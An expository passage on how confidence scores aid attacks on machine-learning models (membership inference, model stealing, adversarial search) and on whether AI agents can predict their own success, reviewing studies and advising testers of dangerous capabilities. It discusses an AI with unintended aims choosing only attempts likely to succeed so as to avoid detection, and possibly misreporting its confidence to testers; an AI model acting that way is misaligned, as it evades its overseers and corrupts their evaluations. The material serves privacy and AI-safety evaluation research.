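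The high scores may also partly reflect differences between the two sets of passages. If the passages from outside the training data are newer, for example, an attack can succeed by recognising recent topics. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, warn that this fault is common. They cite a 2024 study in which Duan and colleagues drew both sets from the same domains and found an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

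It is unclear whether newer models leak less. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used another attack that needs only the text a model generates, and found more recent OpenAI models such as GPT-4o harder to attack. But GPT-5-Chat was the most exposed of the three commercial models that Niu and colleagues tested with a different attack and different passages.

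### Copying a model

A company that charges for each prediction loses money if a customer can copy its model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much easier copying is when the service reports confidence. Take a logistic regression with one input $x$, which gives the answer "yes" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}}.$$

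The log-odds of $p$ are $wx+b$. If the service returns 0.27 for $x=0$ and 0.73 for $x=1$, the log-odds are −1 and 1, so the adversary learns the whole model, $b=-1$ and $w=2$, from two queries. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are normally enough.

An attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" has to search for the point where the answer changes, here $x=0.5$. The attacker can find it to within 0.001 in about ten queries by halving the interval each time, but still won't learn how steeply the probability rises.

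Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in under three minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price for predictions at the time, that many queries would have cost about 74 cents. Decision trees can't be copied by solving equations, as a logistic regression can, but the researchers used the trees' confidence values to help identify which branch an input had followed. Copying two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

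Copies made from labels alone still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs for several kinds of model, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries as copies made from confidence scores. The originals were small models. Nobody could solve for the billions of parameters in a current language model this way, although an attacker could still train a smaller model to imitate its answers.

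### Searching for errors

Scores also speed up the search for an input that a classifier gets wrong, because they show whether each small change helped. If a spam filter returns only the label "spam" both before and after a spammer changes a word, the spammer learns very little.

An attacker who sees only labels can start with an input that the classifier already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the one the attacker wants, without letting the label change back. This usually takes more queries than using the reported confidence, and a service may notice them. An attacker who has copied the filter can search on the copy instead and send only the finished message.

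An attacker can also use confidence to choose among existing inputs. Classifiers A and B are both wrong on 20% of their predictions, so choosing at random finds an error 20% of the time. Choosing only predictions with the classifier's lower confidence raises this to 30% for A (at 0.70 confidence) and 74% for B (at 0.90). B's 0.90 is badly miscalibrated, but the attacker only needs to know which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

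This is most dangerous when a system acts on every prediction. If the system sends low-confidence cases to a reviewer, the attacker needs high-confidence errors, and the scores help much less in finding those. For B, looking only at predictions with confidence 0.98 shortens the average search for such an error from about 67 predictions to about 50.

### Hiding or blurring the scores

The simplest defence is to publish only labels. It removes the quick solution for logistic regression and slows down searches, but it does not stop membership inference. An attacker can simply guess that every record the model gets right was in the training data. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this is right with probability

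$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

The original CIFAR-100 network that Jebreel and Sánchez tested correctly classified 96.8% of its training images and 69.3% of other images, so this guess would be right 64% of the time.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better by estimating the hidden confidence. In a logistic regression, the distance from an input to the point where the label changes is proportional to the log-odds of the confidence, so it carries the same information. They assumed that something similar holds for neural networks, and measured how far they had to alter an input before its label changed. This attack was at least as accurate as one that used all the scores. For data other than images, they added random noise to each record and counted how often the label stayed the same. With 10,000 queries, the attack's accuracy came within four percentage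 points of the score-based attack's.

The attack was also nearly as accurate against MemGuard, a defence that disguises the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. However, these tests used small training sets and heavily overfitted models, and measured success by average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier such attacks need many queries and identify few members when false positives must be rare. Hiding the scores therefore forces attackers to make more queries and may prevent some confident identifications, but it doesn't stop the attacks.

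Rounding the reported confidence protects ordinary records but does little for the unusual ones, which need more protection. If a service rounds to one decimal place, the ordinary record in the earlier example gets 1.0 whether or not it was in the training data. The unusual record typically gets 1.0 if it was in the training data and 0.5 if it wasn't, so an adversary can usually still tell which is the case.

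If the service adds fresh random noise to the confidence in every reply, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the replies. Averaging 100 replies reduces the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by using the same noise whenever an input is repeated, but the attacker can then query slightly altered copies of the input.

A language model's developer can flatten its token probabilities by raising the temperature. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 lowered the AUROC of its membership inference attack by less than 2%. A temperature of 1.5 lowered it by 8.8%, but made the model's text repetitive and incoherent.

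### Training with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee, and apart from a small allowance for rare failures,

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

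With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of the training records, whatever the model reports. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee at that false-positive rate. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) found that weak settings still protect the average record in practice, but leave unusual records exposed to attacks that adjust for difficulty.

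Choquette-Choo and colleagues concluded that only differential privacy and strong *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, meaningfully protected unusual records. Differential privacy makes training slower and the model less accurate. It also doesn't stop someone from copying the model or searching for its errors, because neither attack depends on any single training record.

### What hiding the scores costs honest users

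Hiding confidence scores from an attacker also hides them from honest users, who need them to decide which answers to trust. With the recalibrated classifier B and the earlier penalties of 8 for an error and 1 for an abstention, a user who sees the scores has an average loss of 0.37 per prediction. A user who sees only labels can do no better than abstain on everything, for a loss of 1.00, so hiding the scores adds 0.63 per prediction.

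The service could apply the threshold itself and return either an answer or an abstention. The user's loss would still be only 0.37, and the attacker would see much less. But one threshold can't suit users with different losses, and an attacker can search for the point where an answer becomes an abstention, just as they can search for the point where the label changes. It may be better to give known users, such as those in a hospital, the full scores with a limit on queries, and to give the public only labels.

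### Whether better calibration leaks less

Published results conflict on how calibration affects membership inference. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) finds, through mathematical analysis and simulations, that attacks become more successful as calibration error grows and less successful as the service discloses less of its output. But the paper defines calibration error as the extra confidence a model has in a record because that record was in its training data. In one of its main settings, the model gives the true label an average probability of 0.5 when trained without the record and 0.6 when trained with it. An attack that exploits this difference must do better as the difference grows.

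Calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with accuracy on new data. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) reports both calibration and how much the scores reveal about which examples were in the training data, for a dog-breed classifier. One attack used only the highest score, and another used the top three.

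| Method | Test accuracy | ECE | Attack AUROC, highest score | Attack AUROC, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.7% | 0.251 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 0.058 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 0.056 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7% | 0.510 | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| L2 regularisation | 48.2% | 0.119 | 0.618 | 0.619 |

"To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks" concludes that there is a trade-off between calibration and privacy. An adversary can guess that an image was in the training set if the network is very confident about it. With ordinary training, the network was also very confident about many new images, which made them hard to tell apart from the training images. Label smoothing lowered the network's confidence on new images and so made the training images easier to identify.

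The other rows don't fit a general trade-off between calibration and privacy. The Laplace approximation, which allows for uncertainty in the network's last layer, improved calibration just as much without changing the attacks' success. L2 regularisation improved calibration and reduced leakage, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, and AUROC is a poor measure of how well attacks work at very low false-positive rates.

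Recalibration after training should make little difference to leakage. Platt scaling maps each confidence value to a distinct new value, so an attacker can apply the same mapping to the shadow models and get the same likelihood ratio. Isotonic regression merges some values, so it may hide a little information. Similarly, the temperature of 10 did not protect against the attack that used three scores.

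Leakage depends mainly on how differently a model behaves on its training data and on new data, and a calibration test on new data alone can't detect that difference. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest dividing the average log loss on test data by the average on training data, which takes little computation. For the original CIFAR-10 network the ratio was 71, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only about six percentage points. Their measures against overfitting lowered the ratio to 1.9.

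## An adversary who acts only when confident of success

An adversary can also benefit if its own confidence helps predict whether an attempt will succeed. The adversary may be a person who uses a language model to break into a company's network, or an AI system with aims its developers did not intend. Both can often choose which attempts to make, and can use their confidence beforehand to skip those that would probably fail and expose them.

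### What selection is worth

Suppose an adversary has the same record as classifier B, succeeding on 80% of all tasks and on 98% of the three quarters of tasks where its confidence is high. A plan that needs ten successes in a row works with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.11$ if the adversary takes tasks as they come, and $0.98^{10} = 0.82$ if it takes only those it is confident about. It has to look at only about 13 tasks to find ten suitable ones.

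If the first failure ends the campaign, an adversary with success rate $p$ averages $p/(1-p)$ successes before failing. That is 4 successes at a rate of 80% and 49 at 98%. This assumes that attempts are independent.

When a success gains $G$ and a failure loses $L$, an attempt is worth making if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 0.9 if it loses nine times as much. The table compares four adversaries facing 100 opportunities, half with a success chance of 0.2 and half with 0.8, where a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1.

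| Adversary | Believed chances | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Gain per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell opportunities apart | 0.5 for all | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 0.2 and 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Overconfident | 0.6 and 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Overconfident, but demands 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.30 |

The overconfident adversary always ranks a good opportunity above a bad one, and it has the same $r$ (0.60) and AUROC (0.80) as the calibrated adversary. But both of its estimates are above 0.5, so it attempts everything and gains nothing. An adversary that acts on its estimates without correcting them therefore needs both discrimination and calibration.

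Feedback can correct an adversary's miscalibration. An adversary that expects to succeed in 60% of its attempts at the bad opportunities will succeed in about two of the first ten. A result that low would happen only about 1% of the time if the 60% estimate were right. The adversary can then lower its estimates or, as in the last row, require a higher estimate before acting. Feedback helps much less if the adversary cannot tell good opportunities from bad ones, and it doesn't help if the first few failures get the adversary caught.

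The selective adversary succeeds 40 times, compared with 50 for the adversary that tries everything. But it fails only 10 times instead of 50, so it's likely to go undetected for longer.

Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, applies similar reasoning to fraud. For a scammer, a false positive is someone who takes up weeks of work but never pays. False positives are harder to avoid when victims are rare. Suppose that half of all potential victims answer a scam email, along with 1% of everyone else. If one recipient in 100 is a potential victim, then 34% of those who answer are potential victims. If one in 10,000 is, the share falls to 0.5%, and pursuing the people who answer may not be profitable. Herley argues that scammers say they are from Nigeria because the absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so they waste less time on the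 rest.

### Three experiments with coding tasks

Three experiments that Barkan and colleagues published in December 2025 provide the most direct evidence on whether language models can limit their attempts to those likely to succeed. The researchers were partly concerned with misuse, since an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can foresee which actions will fail and lead to detection.

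In the experiment with 1,140 short Python tasks, Llama, GPT and Claude models received a prompt with a warning that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better than weaker ones on either measure. Successive Claude models became steadily less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to improve too, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the others.

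In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A contract paid \$1 for a correct solution and charged \$1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and was told the outcome. The whole history stayed in the conversation.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were solvable and accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Perfect selection would have earned \$0.50 per contract. The researchers used slightly modified sequences for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

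GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident over the nine contracts, kept accepting most of them and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The models that earned more had mostly not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve. Its stated chances of success fell only a little and remained too high, but it declined far more contracts, like the adversary that requires 0.7 confidence before acting. The prompt had encouraged this with the advice that a past failure meant the models were overconfident and should be "more judicious". An adversary learning from its own failures may not get such clear advice.

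Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were consistent with their estimates. For each level of profit so far, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fitted it. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold $p_T$, a model with profit $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ satisfies

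$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

For example, if a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 0.7, losing a dollar is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad for it as gaining one is good. All the models appeared risk-averse in this way. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the problem was the estimates.

The same decisions could also occur if a model discounts its stated confidence, for example by routinely stating 80% but acting as if its chance of success were 60%. The experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion. In either case, stated overconfidence is weak evidence that a model will act recklessly.

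The third experiment used 499 software repairs, each with up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. Ten models from OpenAI or Anthropic estimated their chance of success after every call. Familiarity with the task helped less than the researchers had expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early, when they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then fell as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first call. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

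Barkan and colleagues infer that poor self-knowledge limits several risks from current models, but that this could change quickly. They tested only ordinary programming tasks. Success at a forbidden act also depends on whether anyone notices, and a model may have far less experience with that than with programming.

### Newer models

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software repairs. Before any repair began, a second copy of the model inspected the code, which it could not change or run, and estimated the chance of success. Another copy estimated it after seeing the finished repair.

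| Model | Success rate | Average estimate before | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for the AUROC of the estimates made in advance run from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so neither model clearly did better than chance. Seeing the finished repair seems to have made the estimates worse, perhaps because a plausible solution raises confidence.

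Even if an AUROC of 0.64 is accurate, it is of little use to an adversary who needs to be nearly sure of success. If confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for successes and failures, as assumed before, a model with this AUROC that succeeds on 27% of tasks would succeed on about 47% of the tenth it is most confident about. That figure would be 65% with an AUROC of 0.75 and 82% with an AUROC of 0.85.

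Platt scaling nearly eliminated the overconfidence in GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact estimates, reducing their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but it can't improve their AUROC of 0.58. Asking the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered the ECE only to 0.30. This prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally on good and bad repairs, but it lowered the other two models' confidence more on bad ones, which may have improved their discrimination.

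Confidence also changed differently during the work than in the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% to 17% as repairs went on. It fell by 46 points for repairs that succeeded and 38 points for those that failed, so the drop was not a sign of failure. Here a separate copy of the model judged the partial work, which may explain why confidence fell rather than rose.

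In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open-weight models to state their confidence in advance on two sets of command-line tasks, one easier and one harder. Overconfidence is measured in percentage points.

| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence | Success, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
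| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

The largest model, GLM-5.2, had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21 against 0.30 to 0.40 for the others (lower is better). Taken at face value, even its estimates were no better than always giving its average success rate, which would have scored 0.20 or better. The estimates might still rank tasks usefully, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

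Agents' decisions can follow their estimates and still turn out badly. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast financial returns and gave the probability that their model would beat the historical average over 360 later months. In 3,990 runs, the commercial agents reported that returns were predictable exactly when this probability was at least 0.5. In one set of simulated data, the forecasts behind positive reports beat the historical average 41% of the time for Opus, against an average stated probability of 59%. The corresponding figures were 48% and 69% for Sol, and 35% and 66% for Terra. Betting on the positive reports at equal stakes would have lost money with all three.

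The unsolved conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues gave to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra are a more extreme case. The model rated all 87 at 50% or higher, so if each success gained one point and each failure lost one, it would have attempted them all. With only 9 successes, it would have lost 69 points overall. Attempting only the 17 it rated at 75% or higher would have reduced the loss to 9 points.

### Knowing the task and knowing oneself

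A model can predict some of its failures by recognising which tasks are hard for every model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models can also predict how their own performance differs from that of other models. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six test sets, then compared the models in pairs. If models can make such predictions, model A should do better than model B on the questions that A said it could answer and B said it could not.

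This was true only slightly more often than chance, and the effect disappeared once Moran and Whiting allowed for some models being more accurate overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could solve it.

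Suvarna and colleagues describe a task to set up a web service, for which Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The contract experiment could not detect this weakness, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all their models had solved or all had failed. The models could choose well with only a general sense of difficulty. That may also be enough for an adversary whose opportunities range from trivial to hopeless. If most are moderately difficult, however, the adversary needs to know its own strengths. Moran and Whiting found that the link between confidence and performance collapsed when they excluded the questions on which all models agreed. Their models gave only yes-or-no judgements about short questions, though, so the result may not hold for long tasks.

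### Training an agent to foresee failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, its chance of eventually succeeding at the task. The reward included a Brier term like the one Damani and colleagues used for single answers, but based on the outcome of the whole task. The tasks came from two kinds of text-based game and a simulated online shop.

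| Setting | AUROC before training | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Household game (ALFWorld) | 0.517 | 0.681 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 0.578 | 0.722 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 0.462 | 0.850 |

After training, steps in the most confident tenth were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. However, these results cover steps throughout recorded attempts, and an attempt that has already run long is probably failing. A predictor using only the number of steps so far and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the three settings. With both controlled for, the trained model's AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. Before training, it would have been near 0.5.

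When the agent instead learned by playing the household game, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Its success rate at the game did not fall. The agent had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

This is the more useful of the two skills for an adversary, which mostly needs to choose between tasks. The training needs only a record of successes and failures, which developers already have, so the weak self-knowledge of current agents is not a safeguard to rely on for long.

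### The same knowledge in honest hands

An honest agent needs the same knowledge to decline work it would do badly. In the contract experiment, a model that learned to turn down bad contracts was a better contractor. An agent that can judge its chances before starting can also hand a hard task to a person before it has done any damage.

In an example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel first and then find that no suitable seat exists, which leaves the user without a flight. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other was changed slightly so that the agent should decline or question it. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair fully right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of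 the pairs right. Models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at stopping when they should.

A model can also recognise a problem without acting on it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a terminal agent based on GPT-5.5 on 64 impossible or ambiguous tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them but properly declined, for the right reason, in only 26.

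Teaching agents to decline tasks can make them less useful. Chen and colleagues kept the model the same and searched for better instructions and control software. In a customer service test, the version they selected only for declining impossible tasks completed 9 of 32 new feasible tasks, down from 19, and was no better at declining new impossible ones. A version selected for both declining impossible tasks and completing feasible ones still completed 19.

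Both studies are mostly about whether anyone could properly do the task, but an agent also needs to know whether it can do the task itself. Many tests give an agent no credit for knowing either. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent gets the same score for correctly guessing a missing record number as for checking it first. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

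Developers can get part of the benefit without making the model better at predicting its own success. They can record how often it succeeds, recalibrate its estimates outside the model, and use a fixed rule to decide which tasks it may attempt. This gives a model with its own aims no new information about when it would succeed. It doesn't protect against a person who misuses the model, since that person can also record how often it succeeds.

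### What testers should report

An average success rate can badly understate the danger from an adversary that acts only when it is confident of success. Suppose that a model succeeds on 18 of the 20 test tasks it is confident about and on 12 of the other 80. At its average success rate of 30%, the probability of ten successes in a row would be about six in a million. If it attempts only tasks it is confident about, its success rate is 90% and that probability rises to about 35%.

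Testers should ask for a probability of success before each attempt and report the success rate among the most confident tenth, quarter and half of the tasks, alongside the overall rate. Hathidara reports success rates for the most confident tenth and quarter of steps, and for the half of tasks with the highest early confidence. The number of tasks behind each figure matters, because 18 successes in 20 attempts could come from a true success rate as low as 72%. To show a success rate of at least 98% with 95% confidence, testers would need 149 successes without a failure.

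Testers should also let the model decline tasks under stated gains and losses, as in the contract experiment, and report its average profit. They can compare this with the profit from the best confidence threshold, chosen on one set of tasks and applied to another. A large difference means the model ranks tasks well but accepts too many or too few. A little feedback could correct this, which testers can check by running the test again after the model has seen some of its results.

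A model with aims of its own might misreport its confidence, so a weak correlation between its reported confidence and its accuracy does not prove that it can't predict which tasks it will succeed at. Testers can get a more cautious estimate without relying on the model's reports. They run every task many times, pick the tasks with the highest success rate in half of the runs, and measure success on those tasks in the other half. This estimates how often an actor could succeed if it knew very well which tasks suited it.

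Some adversaries can also rehearse in private and use only their best attempt. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the easier command-line tasks. A random choice succeeded 42.0% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's own choice 54.2%, and GLM-5.2's choice 64.6%. Where rehearsal is realistic, the success rate of single attempts underestimates how often an adversary would succeed, even on tasks the adversary has chosen.

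A test of dangerous abilities should keep the tasks that models nearly always solve, because a selective adversary would choose those tasks. Test designers often remove them because they no longer distinguish one model from another.
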